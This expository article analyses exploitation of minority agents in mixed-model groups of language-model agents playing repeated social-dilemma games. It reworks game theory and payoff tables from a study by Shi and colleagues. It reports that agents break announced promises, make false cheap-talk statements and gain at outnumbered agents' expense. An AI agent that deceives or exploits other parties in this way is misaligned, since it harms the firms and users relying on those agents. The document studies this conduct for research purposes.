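# Exploitation of minority agents in groups of different language models

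## Mixed-model groups and what counts as exploiting a minority

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to make its decisions. The program gives the model a goal and a record of events so far, the model writes a reply, and the program carries out the reply as an action, such as messaging another agent, querying a database or ordering from a supplier. Several agents can work on one task together. In the teams that *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) examines, each agent has its own conversation with the model and shares information with the others only through messages or shared files. A group is multi-turn when its agents act repeatedly. *Dr. MAS* (2026), which is about training such groups, describes the exchange as a series of steps, each consisting of the conversation so far, the next text and the agent that produces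 it. Because each step includes the earlier conversation, an early statement can affect everything after it.

In a mixed-model group, the agents run on at least two different language models. In a single-model group, they all run on the same one, even if they have different jobs. *Aligning AI Teams* studies single-model groups, testing five Anthropic models one at a time. Researchers usually call mixed-model groups "heterogeneous", but they use the word loosely. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) applies it both to groups with different models and to groups whose agents only have different jobs, whereas *Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) requires different models.

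Suppose five small firms share a supply account and split the bill equally. Each firm has a purchasing agent from a different provider, and the agents place orders every month. Providers often build their products on another company's model, so agents from different providers can share a model. In this example, four of the agents run on one model and the fifth runs on another.

Arrangements like this are becoming easier to set up. Google created the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) as a common standard for messages between agents. The Linux Foundation, which hosted the project, reports in *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* (2026) that the protocol is in production use across vendors in supply chains, finance and insurance. Its figure counts supporting organisations and doesn't show how many groups of agents now share costs or profits. More cautiously, Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol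 gets a new home* (2026) says that open standards could make it easier to mix agents from different providers.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact. In one of their experiments, they trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, following American rules, and another to pull over to the left, following Indian ones. Either rule works if everybody follows it, but together the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while copies without this training failed in 2 of 40. Both drivers wanted to clear the path, so neither gained from the failure. Exploitation requires interests that partly diverge, as they do in the shared bill.

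### The shared bill as a game

In an invented example, a standard order is worth 40 to a firm and costs 20, while a premium order is worth 60 and costs 50. Each agent tries to maximize its payoff, which is the worth of its order minus a fifth of the total bill.

| Premium orders among the five | Payoff from a standard order | Payoff from a premium order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | – |
| 1 | 14 | 34 |
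| 2 | 8 | 28 |
| 3 | 2 | 22 |
| 4 | −4 | 16 |
| 5 | – | 10 |

Switching from standard to premium adds 20 to the value of a firm's order and 30 to the shared bill. The firm pays 6 of that 30 and the other four pay the remaining 24, so it gains 14 whatever they order. Ordering premium is therefore a dominant strategy, an action that gives its player a higher payoff than any alternative regardless of what the others choose. When all five order premium, each earns 10, but each would earn 20 if all five ordered standard. All five ordering premium is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no firm can improve its payoff by changing only its own order. Hammond and colleagues call a situation a social dilemma when selfish incentives diverge from the collective good in this way.

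Monthly ordering makes this a repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice each month and can see earlier results. Repetition can sustain standard orders because an agent can answer a premium order this month with one of its own next month. This threat weakens if everybody knows which month is the last. An agent does better by ordering premium in that month, since no one can retaliate afterward. The month before it then has no future cooperation to protect, so the same reasoning applies there and to every earlier month.

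The agents may also announce what they are going to order. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk because they cost nothing to send and bind nobody. Cheap talk works well among agents with identical goals. One agent announces a move, the rest follow, and, as Hammond and colleagues note, nobody has a reason to lie. When agents share a bill, everybody has a reason to lie, because an agent saves 6 for every other agent that its promise of a standard order persuades to order standard, and it gains a further 14 by breaking the promise. Announcements can change payoffs only by changing somebody's order, and they don't change the order of an agent that always plays the dominant strategy. An agent that switches to standard in response gives up 14, while one that switches to premium costs each of the others 6.

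### Two meanings of "minority"

The fifth purchasing agent is a minority agent because another model has more agents in the group than its own model does. This stays true whatever the agent says or orders. An opinion minority is an agent whose answer or view differs from the one most of the group holds, whatever model it runs on. If the five agents argue about suppliers, and one of the four that share a model prefers a supplier nobody else wants, that agent belongs to both the model majority and the opinion minority. Older work in game theory uses "minority" in a third sense. In *The Minority Game with Variable Payoffs*, each agent chooses one of two sides and aims to be in the minority, because agents on the smaller side win a point.

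Much of the research on outnumbered language-model agents concerns opinion minorities and often uses the terms conformity and sycophancy. Conformity is moving towards a view because most of the group holds it. Sycophancy is agreeing with or deferring to another party more than the evidence warrants. It can involve just one other party, as when a chatbot drops a correct answer because its user objects. A lone agent that gives way to four others could be showing either tendency or both. An experimenter can separate them by first varying how many agents disagree while keeping their standing the same, then keeping the number fixed while raising the standing of one of them, for example by making it the boss.

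An agent that gives way to the majority may also be right to do so. Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question. Both answers are equally likely at the outset, and each agent is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. If four agents give one answer and the fifth gives the other, the odds favour the four by (0.7/0.3)³, or about 13 to 1, and the fifth should change its answer. Independence is doubtful, however, when the four run on one model; Hammond and colleagues list correlated failures among the risks of relying on similar systems. If the four always err together, their agreement is no more evidence than a single answer, and the odds drop to even. The fifth agent can't tell from the answers alone whether the four are independent, so researchers studying conformity have to establish how strong the evidence from the majority's agreement was before they can call giving way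 a fault.

An opinion minority that gives in to the majority may lose accuracy or influence without losing money, so whether a minority agent loses money must be measured separately.

### When a payoff gap is exploitation

The payoff gap is the minority agents' mean payoff minus the majority agents' mean payoff. If the fifth purchasing agent orders standard while the other four order premium, the gap is −4 − 16 = −20. The gap measures inequality, but not whether the fifth agent lost anything by being in this group or whether anybody profited.

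The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) describes exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone, using their vulnerability for one's own benefit. Not all advantage-taking is wrong, and the entry gives the example of a chess player who exploits a weakness in an opponent's defence. Harmful exploitation leaves the victim worse off than they were before and than they were entitled to be. Because payoffs don't show entitlements or intentions, exploitation measured from payoffs means only an unequal outcome in which one side gains through play that leaves the other worse off than a stated baseline, and it implies no malice or plan.

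The obvious baseline for each model is what it earns in a single-model group playing the same game. Call the fifth agent's model L and the majority's model G. Suppose that in single-model groups, L agents all order standard and earn 20 each, while G agents all order premium and earn 10 each. One L agent among four G agents then earns −4, which is 24 below its baseline, and each G agent earns 16, which is 6 above its own. This is exploitation because the G agents gain at the L agent's expense. If the L agent had instead lost money by failing to claim a discount due to its own firm, nobody else would have gained, and the loss would not count as exploitation.

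Results from mixed groups show why a minority agent's payoff should be compared with what its model earns among its own kind, not only with its partners' payoffs. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, put one or two agents of one model among agents of another in six repeated games. In a fishing game, a lone agent on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 that announced first earned 0.57 less per round than the four agents around it, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Yet its payoff of 1.24 was no worse than the 1.12 that GPT-5.2 agents averaged among themselves, so the gap did not reflect a loss from being in the minority. A game of joint effort produced a large loss with almost no gap. Claude agents earned 5.00 a round among themselves, but a lone Claude agent that announced last among four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.78, within 0.01 of its partners.

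The single-model baseline has a weakness. Among four premium orders, the L agent could have earned at most 10, not the baseline's 20. Of the 24 it lost, 10 came from its partners' orders and 14 from its own decision to keep ordering standard. One might call the second part a mistake rather than exploitation. That is partly a matter of wording, but the L agent could have recovered only the 14 by playing better.

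The comparison has a philosophical precedent. According to Zwolinski and Wertheimer (2016), in *Notes to Exploitation*, one condition in the economist John Roemer's account of exploitation is that the exploited group would be better off if it withdrew with its per-capita share of society's alienable property. A single-model group is roughly equivalent to this withdrawal, since the L agents leave and deal only with one another.

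Measures of the whole group's performance can miss exploitation. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* concludes that heterogeneous capabilities consistently improve multi-agent systems, including their task performance, but a group's total can rise while one member's payoff falls. Hammond and colleagues define conflict as an outcome that could be improved for some agent without making any other worse off, in a setting where interests partly diverge. When one agent orders premium and four order standard, the outcome is not conflict by this definition, because the premium buyer's 34 is the highest payoff in the game and any change would reduce it. But the other four agents earn 14 when they could have earned 20. Hammond and colleagues discuss the distribution of gains separately, as "agentic inequality", the prospect that more powerful agents will out-negotiate or exploit weaker ones.

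### Which model, how many, and when it speaks

Suppose a study puts one L agent among four G agents, lets it announce first, and finds that it loses money. The L agent differs from the others in its model, in being the only one of its kind, and in its position in the order of announcing or speaking. Any of these differences could cause the loss. Model L may tend to order standard. A lone agent may be vulnerable to any convention the other four share. The first agent must announce before hearing the others, though the four statements the last agent hears may all be false.

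To test whether the model is responsible, the experimenter swaps the roles and puts one G agent among four L agents. If being outnumbered causes the loss, the lone G agent should now lose and the payoff gap should stay negative. If the cause is how L plays against G, the gap should turn positive. With the fixed habits assumed above, the G agent earns 34 and each L agent 14, a gap of +20. The L agents are now the majority, and each still earns 6 less than its baseline. Calling L an "exploited minority" would be misleading, since it loses in both roles. The result would also be weak evidence about L in general, because L might not lose to a third model. Three models give six ordered pairings of minority and majority, and Shi and colleagues test all six.

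Testing the effect of numbers means keeping the same two models and changing how many agents run on each. The payoff gap, which is the minority's payoff minus the majority's, can be a poor guide in such a test. In the table, each L agent earns −4, 2, 8, 14 and then 20 as L agents replace G agents one by one, but while both models are present, each L agent earns 20 less than each G agent. The payoff gap is therefore −20 with one or two L agents and +20 with three or four, and the sign flips only because G has become the minority. The change for the L agents is in their distance from the baseline. If the difference between the two models' payoffs did change with the count, it would mean in this game that the agents order differently depending on the mix of models in their group. Evolutionary game theory has long studied how the success of a behaviour depends on how common it is, and Hammond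 and colleagues suggest applying that work to AI agents.

The simplest way to test the effect of position is to move the same lone minority agent from first to last and change nothing else. Shi and colleagues do this, but in their groups with two minority agents, those agents are second and fourth. Going from one minority agent to two therefore changes their positions as well as their number, so the difference in payoffs cannot be attributed to number alone.

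Earlier research on game-playing agents used these designs. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) distinguishes a resident mode, in which the agents under test outnumber unfamiliar agents, from a visitor mode, in which the unfamiliar agents outnumber them. It also has a "universalization" mode, in which all players are of one type. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) used the first two modes in a contest for language-model agents. Contestants supplied only the code around the language model, and the organisers kept the model itself out of the competition so that contestants with bigger budgets could not buy a better one. Because a visitor in that contest is outnumbered by agents with a different strategy, we cannot infer from its score what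 happens to an agent outnumbered by agents running a different model.

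## What the rules of each game let one model take from another

Shi and colleagues' six games all have five players, who announce in turn what they will do and then choose at the same time. The games differ in how one player's choice affects the others. In some, an agent that holds back always gives money to the rest, while in others it may give them nothing, even when it finishes far behind. The rules and payoffs are simple enough that we can work out what a payoff gap can mean in each game before any model plays it.

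### The Diner's Dilemma

This game has the same structure as the purchasing agents' shared bill. An expensive dish gives its buyer joy worth 10 and adds 8 to the bill, a cheap dish gives 5 and adds 2, and the five diners split the bill equally. A diner who switches from cheap to expensive gains 5 in joy and adds 6 to the bill, of which it pays a fifth, or 1.20. It is 3.80 better off whatever the others order, so ordering the expensive dish is a dominant strategy. The switch also makes each of the other four diners pay 1.20 more.

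If k of the five diners order the expensive meal, each diner pays 2 + 1.20k. Those who order the cheap meal then earn 3 − 1.20k, and those who order the expensive one earn 8 − 1.20k. Each diner earns 3.00 when everyone orders cheap and 2.00 when everyone orders expensive. If only one diner orders expensive, that diner earns 6.80 and the others earn 1.80 each. If only one orders cheap, that diner earns −1.80 and the others earn 3.20 each. Shi and colleagues' table of Diner's payoffs reverses the columns for this last case, showing 3.20 for the lone cheap diner and −1.80 for the others, but their payoff formula gives the correct order.

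Since everybody pays the same share, two diners' payoffs in a round differ by 5 if they order different dishes and by 0 if they order the same one. Let q be how often the minority orders the expensive dish and p how often the majority does. The minority's mean payoff minus the majority's is then 5(q − p), with one minority agent or with two. A gap of −2.50 means that the minority ordered the expensive dish 50 percentage points less often than the majority.

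The gap doesn't determine how much anybody earned. One minority agent among four others has a mean payoff of

3 + 5q − 1.20(q + 4p) = 3 + 3.8q − 4.8p,

and each majority agent averages 3 + 0.2p − 1.2q. These formulas hold even if the agents' orders are correlated, because each order adds a fixed amount to every payoff. They also work backwards. If a lone agent's mean payoff is m and the gap is g, then p = 3 + 0.76g − m and q = p + g/5. A payoff of 0.10 with a gap of −2.50, for example, means that the majority ordered expensive every time and the lone agent half the time. Anyone can therefore recover how often each side ordered expensive from two published averages.

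When one diner orders the cheap meal and the other four order the expensive one, the lone diner gives up 3.80 and saves each of the others 1.20, which leaves it 5 behind each of them. As with the shared bill, this counts as exploitation if the lone diner's model orders the cheap meal at home and the other model orders the expensive one.

### The other five games

| Game | Choice | Payoff to one agent | Payoff gap in a round |
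|---|---|---|---|
| Public Goods | Contribute 0–5 of 5 tokens | 5 − own contribution + 0.3 × total contributions | Majority's mean contribution − minority's |
| Weakest Link | Effort of 0–5 | 3 × lowest effort in the group − 2 × own effort | 2 × (majority's mean effort − minority's) |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Catch 0–5 fish | Own catch if the total is at most 15, otherwise 0 | Minority's mean catch − majority's, or 0 if the total exceeds 15 |
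| Volunteer's Dilemma | Volunteer or not | 0 for a volunteer; 1 for the others if anyone volunteers; −5 each if nobody does | Majority's share volunteering − minority's |
| El Farol Bar | Go to the bar or stay home | 0 at home; 10 at the bar if at most two go; −5 at the bar if three or more go | 10 × (minority's share going − majority's), or −5 times that difference if three or more go |

Public Goods is the game most similar to the Diner's Dilemma. Each token put into the pool costs its owner a net 0.70 and pays each of the other players 0.30. Contributing nothing is the dominant strategy, although everyone earns 7.50 if all contribute everything and only 5.00 if nobody contributes. If one player contributes everything and the other four contribute nothing, the contributor earns 1.50 and the others earn 6.50 each. The contribution adds 1.50 to each of the others' payoffs, slightly more than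 a diner gains when another diner orders the cheap dish. The gaps that Shi and colleagues measured in Public Goods never exceed 0.45. The rules allow much larger gaps, so the two sides must have contributed similar amounts.

In Weakest Link, every agent receives the same reward, which depends on the lowest effort in the group, so any effort above that level is wasted. An agent can lose heavily by misjudging its partners, but they can't profit from its mistake. If one agent chooses effort 5 and the other four choose 0, it earns −10 and they earn 0, as they would have without its effort. That gap of −10 is twice as large as any in the Diner's Dilemma. If one agent chooses 0 and the other four choose 5, the gap is +10, but the lone agent still earns 0, when matching the others would have earned it 5.00. An agent's extra effort helps the rest only while its effort is the lowest.

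In the fishing game, one agent can earn more than the others without reducing their payoffs. If four agents catch 2 fish each and the fifth catches 5, the total is 13 and the lake survives. The fifth is 3 ahead, and the others keep what they would have had if it had also caught 2. If the total exceeds 15, everybody gets nothing, so no agent can raise its own payoff at another's expense while the other catches stay fixed. It can do so only if the others expect it to make a large catch and catch less themselves. An equal split of the limit gives each agent 3. If four agents cut their total from 12 to 10 so that the fifth can take 5, they lose 0.50 each on average and it gains 2. The majority also has an advantage because four agents can destroy the lake by catching 4 each, whatever the fifth does.

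An agent that volunteers gets a payoff 1 lower than if another agent had volunteered instead. If nobody else volunteers, though, volunteering raises its own payoff by 5 and each other agent's by 6. A volunteer may therefore trail the rest of the group and still be better off than if it had refused. The gap in this game can't exceed 1 in either direction, so a gap of 0.50 is half the maximum. In El Farol, a lone minority agent can finish anywhere from 5 behind to 10 ahead, so the same gap is trivial there, and raw gaps from different games shouldn't be ranked against each other.

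In El Farol, the bar has room for two agents. An agent that stays home earns 0 however many others go, so a lone visitor can finish 10 ahead of four agents that have lost nothing. Those four do forgo a possible gain, since five agents sharing the two places fairly would average 4.00 each. Shi and colleagues expect the gap to shrink in El Farol because compliance there doesn't straightforwardly transfer welfare. Yet one of their pairings, a Claude agent announcing last among four agents on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, produced a gap of 8.51. The four Llama agents averaged 0.04, about what Llama agents earned among themselves, so they had no measurable loss despite the large gap.

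*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of the same games, measures how much an agent could gain by breaking its announcement in a single round, assuming that everyone else does what they announced. This incentive is the best payoff the agent could get by choosing freely minus the payoff from keeping its word. It is always 3.80 for a diner that has announced the cheap meal and 0 for one that has announced the expensive meal.

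Shi and colleagues find that every profitable broken promise harms the group in the Diner's Dilemma and Public Goods, while none does in the Volunteer's Dilemma and El Farol. For example, if two agents have promised to volunteer, one can drop out and gain 1 without lowering anyone else's payoff. In Tragedy of the Commons, they classify some profitable broken promises as harmful to the group and others as harmless, but they define group welfare separately for each game. If only payoffs are counted, a fisher that gains by changing its own catch never takes anything from the others.

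### When an announcement should change what others do

In the best-known model of cheap talk, from Sobel and Crawford's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, and the receiver's action determines the welfare of both. In equilibrium the sender in effect reports only a range within which the truth lies. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain why with the example of a job applicant who wants her employer to think she is slightly more able than she is. If the employer subtracted a fixed amount from her claim, she would add that amount back. But if the employer distinguishes only a few broad levels of ability, claiming the next level up may get her a job she can't handle, so she does better to tell the truth. The more she wants to exaggerate, the fewer levels she can credibly report. When two parties' interests are directly opposed,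 every equilibrium gives them the same payoffs as one in which the talk means nothing, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare.

In the six games, every agent knows the payoffs but not what the others intend to do. Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for announcements of intentions. A message is self-signaling if the speaker wants others to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry it out once others believe it. If two friends want to dine together and one tells the other "I'm off to Eatery 2", her message passes both tests.

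A promise to order cheap fails both tests. The diner wants the others to order cheap whatever it plans to do itself, and it still gains 3.80 by breaking its word after they believe it. Farrell and Rabin conclude the same about the prisoner's dilemma, the two-player game in which each side does better by not cooperating. Talk doesn't help the players, because not cooperating remains dominant whatever they say. An announcement of "expensive" is more credible, since the speaker does better by following through, but it gives a listener no more reason to change its order than a promise of "cheap" does.

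If a lone agent believes four promises to order cheap, and the promises are true, it earns 3.00 by ordering cheap and 6.80 by ordering expensive. Trust alone therefore gives a payoff-maximizing agent no reason to order cheap. It must also want to return the favour, expect some benefit in later rounds, or have a habit of ordering cheap that doesn't depend on the announcements. Farrell and Rabin cite evidence that, for moderate stakes, people play the prisoner's dilemma as if each wanted to cooperate provided the other does. Shi and colleagues, however, instruct each agent in their experiment to maximize its own payout.

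Announcements are more useful in Weakest Link. Any common level of effort is a Nash equilibrium, and everyone prefers the highest, so "I'll put in 5" is self-committing. A speaker that plans to make no effort earns 0 whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by lying. Announcements are harder to trust in the stag hunt, a related two-player game. Two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but one who plans to catch rabbits still prefers the other to go after the stag, because that leaves more rabbits. The game theorist Robert Aumann therefore argued that such promises are not credible. Farrell and Rabin take this argument seriously but suspect that talk would still help a good deal.

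El Farol and the Volunteer's Dilemma reward agents that can coordinate on different actions. "I'm going" is a credible announcement if the others respond by leaving room, and so is "I won't volunteer" if somebody else then does. But every agent would like to make the same announcement. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) analyses firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. It shows that talk lets them coordinate partially, but that even a small conflict of interest prevents complete coordination. This result doesn't carry over directly to agents that speak in turn. If they believe each other, the first two speakers can claim both places at the bar, while an agent that has heard four refusals does best to volunteer. In the fishing game, an agent also benefits from sounding greedy, because a false promise of a small catch encourages the others to take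 more and destroy the lake.

Agents may rationally ignore talk even where it could help. If listeners ignore every message, speakers might as well say anything, which gives listeners good reason to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin call this a babbling equilibrium, and they think it absurd to predict it for people who share a language and have no reason to lie. But both babbling and informative equilibria require speakers and listeners to have matching expectations about what messages mean. Agents on two different models may not have them, and Shi and colleagues attribute the gaps they found to such a mismatch.

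### What changes when the rounds repeat

Over ten rounds, a diner's order can also affect what the others order later. Suppose all five order the cheap meal until somebody orders the expensive one, and then all order the expensive one for good, which economists call a trigger strategy. The first diner to switch gains 3.80 once and loses 1.00 in each later round, so an agent that expects at least four more rounds does better by not switching. In Public Goods, an agent that withholds all five tokens gains 3.50 once and loses 2.50 in each later round, so it does better by contributing if it expects at least two more rounds. Farrell and Rabin note a weakness in proposals of this kind. A player that intends to cheat would still like the other to adopt a trigger strategy, so the proposal is self-committing but not self-signaling.

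Shi and colleagues' prompts don't state the number of rounds, so the agents can't reason backward from a known last one. After each round, the agents see every announcement, action and payoff. Each agent then rates the others' trustworthiness from 1 to 5 and adds a short comment, and these appear in its next planning prompt. Agents thus have what they need to reward and punish each other. But the prompts don't mention that payoffs add up over the rounds, so an agent can treat each round as a separate game without disobeying its instructions.

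Punishment is also much easier for the majority. A diner that orders expensive gains 3.80 a round and loses 1.20 for each neighbour that retaliates. It loses 3.60 if three retaliate, which is too little to deter it, but 4.80 if all four do, which is enough. Four agents on one model can therefore deter a lone minority agent by threatening to order expensive, while the lone agent's threat is too weak to deter any one of them. Its threat would work if the four chose together, because ordering expensive would raise their payoffs only from 3.00 to 3.20, and retaliation would cut them to 2.00. Agents on one model may well behave alike, but in the experiment each chooses separately.

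If one agent always orders expensive, the other four no longer gain from ordering cheap, even as a team. Each expensive order one of them places adds 5 to that agent's joy and only 4.80 to what the four pay between them. In Public Goods, four contributors can still gain by cooperating when the fifth gives nothing, because they get back 1.20 between them for every token they put in. If they give everything, they earn 6.00 each, compared with 5.00 if all four stopped, while the fifth earns 11.00. Whether they are being exploited depends on the baseline. Compared with playing in a group made up only of their own model, they lose 1.50 each if that group contributes everything and gain 1.00 each if it contributes nothing.

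Repetition also lets agents take turns, so a payoff gap in one round of El Farol or the Volunteer's Dilemma is weak evidence of unfairness. If five agents shared the volunteering equally, each would volunteer twice in ten rounds and average a payoff of 0.80 per round. If they shared the bar equally, each would go four times and average 4.00. A lone minority agent sharing the bar this way would earn 7.50 more than the majority's average in the four rounds it went and 5.00 less in the other six, so its payoff gap over the ten rounds would be zero.

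## The central experiment: one model outnumbered in six repeated games

Shi and colleagues, who presented their study at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick (GPT, Claude and Llama for short) in six repeated games, each played by five agents. In 18 conditions, one for each model in each game, all five agents ran on the same model. In the other 108, one or two agents ran on a different model from the rest. These conditions combined six ordered pairings of minority and majority models, the six games and three speaking orders: a lone minority agent announcing first, a lone one announcing last, or two announcing second and fourth. The payoffs in this section come from the groups in which a lone minority agent announced first.

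### One round, step by step

Each round has four steps, and each agent calls its model once per step. In the first step, the agent reads the rules and then writes a plan that no other agent sees. The plan covers what the agent intends to do, what it will announce and how it will react to the others' announcements.

The agents then make their announcements one at a time, in an order fixed for the whole trial. Each sees its own plan and the earlier announcements, then writes the group a message stating an action and some reasoning, for example that it will order cheap to keep the bill down. Once all five have spoken, each agent privately chooses its action. The round ends with the trust scores and comments described earlier.

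In the published prompt templates, those scores and comments are the only record of earlier rounds that an agent receives. It sees them when it plans and when it updates them at the end of the round. The prompts for announcing and choosing contain the current plan but not the scores, so an agent that lost money to a broken promise can act on that experience in the next round only if its new plan reflects it.

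The prompts also don't tell an agent which models the others run on. Agents have letters for names, and a Llama agent among four GPT agents gets the same instructions as the rest. It doesn't know that it is the only Llama agent, and neither do the other four, unless they can tell from its wording or play. The experiment therefore tests how the models ordinarily behave together, and provides little evidence about whether they would gang up on an agent they knew to be different.

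Each condition had 20 trials of ten rounds, with nothing carried over between trials. A single-model condition contains 1,000 choices, and the whole study contains about 126,000.

### A lone Llama agent in the Diner's Dilemma

In groups made up of a single model, all three models play this game very consistently. Every GPT agent earned exactly 2.00 in every round, which is possible only if none of them ever ordered the cheap dish. The averages and standard deviations for the other two models are consistent with one cheap order in 1,000 for Claude and five expensive orders in 1,000 for Llama. These counts are calculated from the published payoffs. Because Llama agents nearly always ordered the cheap dish, they averaged 2.99 a round, about 1 more than the other two models.

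The order rates in the table below are also calculated, using the two average payoffs in each row. They are accurate to about one percentage point.

| Group | Minority's payoff | Majority's payoff | Minority ordered expensive | Majority ordered expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Llama, 4 GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 | 69% | 100% |
| 1 Llama, 4 Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 | 48% | 100% |
| 1 GPT, 4 Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 | 34% | 3% |
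| 1 Claude, 4 Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 | 89% | 8% |
| 1 GPT, 4 Claude | 2.00 | 2.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 Claude, 4 GPT | 2.00 | 2.00 | 100% | 100% |

Among GPT agents, the lone Llama earned 2.17 less a round than Llama agents earned in all-Llama groups. Among Claude agents, it earned 2.97 less and finished close to zero. Each majority agent gained much less than the Llama lost. GPT agents earned 0.37 more than in groups of their own model, and Claude agents earned 0.62 more. Both results count as exploitation because the majority gained through play that left the Llama below its baseline. This exploitation isn't visible in the group's total earnings. One Llama and four GPT agents together earned 10.30 a round, slightly more than the 10.00 that five GPT agents earned.

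The Llama agent almost never ordered the expensive dish among other Llama agents, but it did so about half the time among Claude agents and more than two-thirds of the time among GPT agents. If it had ordered the expensive dish every time, it would have earned 2.00. So about 0.99 of its loss in each group came from its partners' orders, which it couldn't avoid. The rest came from its own cheap orders, which lost it 1.18 among GPT agents and 1.98 among Claude agents.

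Ordering expensive 69% of the time means about three cheap orders in ten rounds, but the average doesn't show when they came. A Llama agent that ordered cheap in the first three rounds and expensive from then on would have the same ten-round average as one that ordered cheap every so often throughout. Over 100 rounds, the first agent's payoff would average only 0.15 a round less than its partners', while the second's would still average 1.55 less. Shi and colleagues report that the gaps appear in the first round and persist through all ten. However, they support this with averages over all rounds, and they publish round-by-round payoffs only for single-model groups. Their description may well be right, but readers can't check it against the published tables.

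Neither Claude nor GPT gained at the other's expense. Whichever of them was outnumbered, every agent ordered the expensive option and earned 2.00, the same as in a group made up only of its own model. Being outnumbered is therefore not enough to make an agent lose.

### Swapping the roles

When a single GPT or Claude agent joined four Llama agents, the Llamas again earned less than that agent. They also earned less than they did in all-Llama groups, by 0.39 each with a GPT agent and by 1.04 each with a Claude agent. Llama loses to these two models in this game whether it is the minority or the majority, but a Llama agent loses much more when it is the only Llama in the group.

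The game's rules account for most of the difference in the size of the losses. Every expensive order costs each of the other diners 1.20, so a diner who always orders cheap loses 4.80 if the other four order expensive and only 1.20 if one of them does. If each model's ordering habits stayed fixed, a lone Llama would lose four times as much as each Llama in a majority. The lone Llama's measured loss was 5.6 times as large with GPT and 2.9 times as large with Claude.

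However, a majority can lose more in total. Four Llama agents together lost about 4.16 a round to a single Claude agent, while a single Llama agent lost 2.97 a round among four Claude agents. Having the majority would not have protected a company running the four Llama agents.

Llama's gap with GPT was 1.55 in both roles, but the two models played differently in each. In groups with four GPT agents, nearly everybody ordered expensive. In groups with four Llama agents, nearly everybody ordered cheap, including the GPT agent about two-thirds of the time. In all-GPT groups, GPT had never ordered cheap in 1,000 orders. If the lone GPT agent had always ordered expensive and the Llamas had played as they did, it would have earned about 6.67 instead of 4.15, and each Llama would have earned about 0.79 less. Claude stayed much closer to its usual play.

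The Llama and GPT agents' orders would have been hard to predict from how each model behaved in a group of its own copies. This supports Shi and colleagues' practical advice to test the actual combination of models before deploying it.

### The other five games

For each mixed group, the table below lists the lone agent's payoff, then the majority's average payoff, which is the lone agent's payoff minus the published gap.

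| Group | El Farol | Fishing | Volunteer's Dilemma | Public Goods | Weakest Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 GPT | −0.88 | 1.12 | −0.73 | 5.15 | 0.62 |
| 5 Claude | 0.71 | 1.15 | −1.39 | 5.59 | 5.00 |
| 5 Llama | 0.01 | 2.05 | −0.38 | 5.38 | 2.44 |
| 1 Llama, 4 GPT | 1.34 / −0.37 | 1.39 / 1.50 | −0.75 / −0.22 | 4.87 / 5.10 | −0.06 / 0.32 |
| 1 Llama, 4 Claude | −0.35 / −1.57 | 1.43 / 2.10 | −0.71 / −0.09 | 4.85 / 5.21 | 3.87 / 3.71 |
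| 1 GPT, 4 Llama | 1.30 / 0.06 | 2.77 / 2.01 | 0.01 / −0.45 | 5.41 / 5.40 | 1.82 / 1.67 |
| 1 Claude, 4 Llama | 7.40 / 0.04 | 3.58 / 2.08 | 0.18 / −0.33 | 5.34 / 5.24 | 2.29 / 2.33 |
| 1 GPT, 4 Claude | −0.33 / 1.60 | 1.24 / 1.81 | −0.98 / −1.10 | 5.72 / 5.38 | 3.79 / 3.84 |
| 1 Claude, 4 GPT | 4.35 / 0.69 | 1.71 / 1.43 | −1.05 / −0.76 | 5.02 / 5.00 | 1.45 / 1.53 |

The largest gap in the table is in El Farol, where a lone Claude agent earned 7.40 and the four Llama agents around it averaged 0.04. As in the groups where Claude announced last, the Llama agents lost nothing. Llama agents hardly ever go to the bar. The payoffs imply that in 200 rounds among themselves, one agent went once. With the bar empty, the Claude agent went in roughly three rounds out of four. One Llama agent could have joined it each time and earned 10 without lowering Claude's payoff.

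Mixing models generally seems to help in El Farol. In five of the six pairings, both the minority and the majority earned at least as much as they did in groups of their own model. The exception was a lone Llama among Claude agents, where both sides earned less, although the Llama finished 1.22 ahead. Agents on the same model may tend to make the same choice, which overcrowds a bar that holds only two. All-GPT groups had a negative average payoff because of overcrowding, the only source of payoffs below zero.

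The fishing game is closer to exploitation. All-Llama groups never destroyed the lake. Their lowest payoff in any round was 1.00, and each agent caught about 2 fish, for a total of around 10 of the permitted 15. All-Claude groups destroyed it in the first round of all 20 trials and repeatedly afterwards. When one Llama agent joined four Claude agents, it earned 1.43, which was 0.62 less than in an all-Llama group, while each Claude agent earned 0.95 more than in an all-Claude group. If the Llama agent kept catching 2 fish, these payoffs imply that the lake survived in about 70% of rounds and that the Claude agents caught about 3 each in those rounds. In that case, the Llama agent's small catch left room for the Claude agents' larger ones, and it shared the loss whenever they took too much.

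When the roles were reversed, the result differed from the one in the Diner's Dilemma. A lone Claude agent earned 3.58 from the lake and a lone GPT agent 2.77, but the Llama agents around them earned 2.08 and 2.01, almost exactly what they earned in all-Llama groups. Llama agents earned less than the other model in both roles, but they earned less than in all-Llama groups only when outnumbered. Of the six games, this one gives the clearest sign that being in the minority can affect whether an agent's earnings fall at all.

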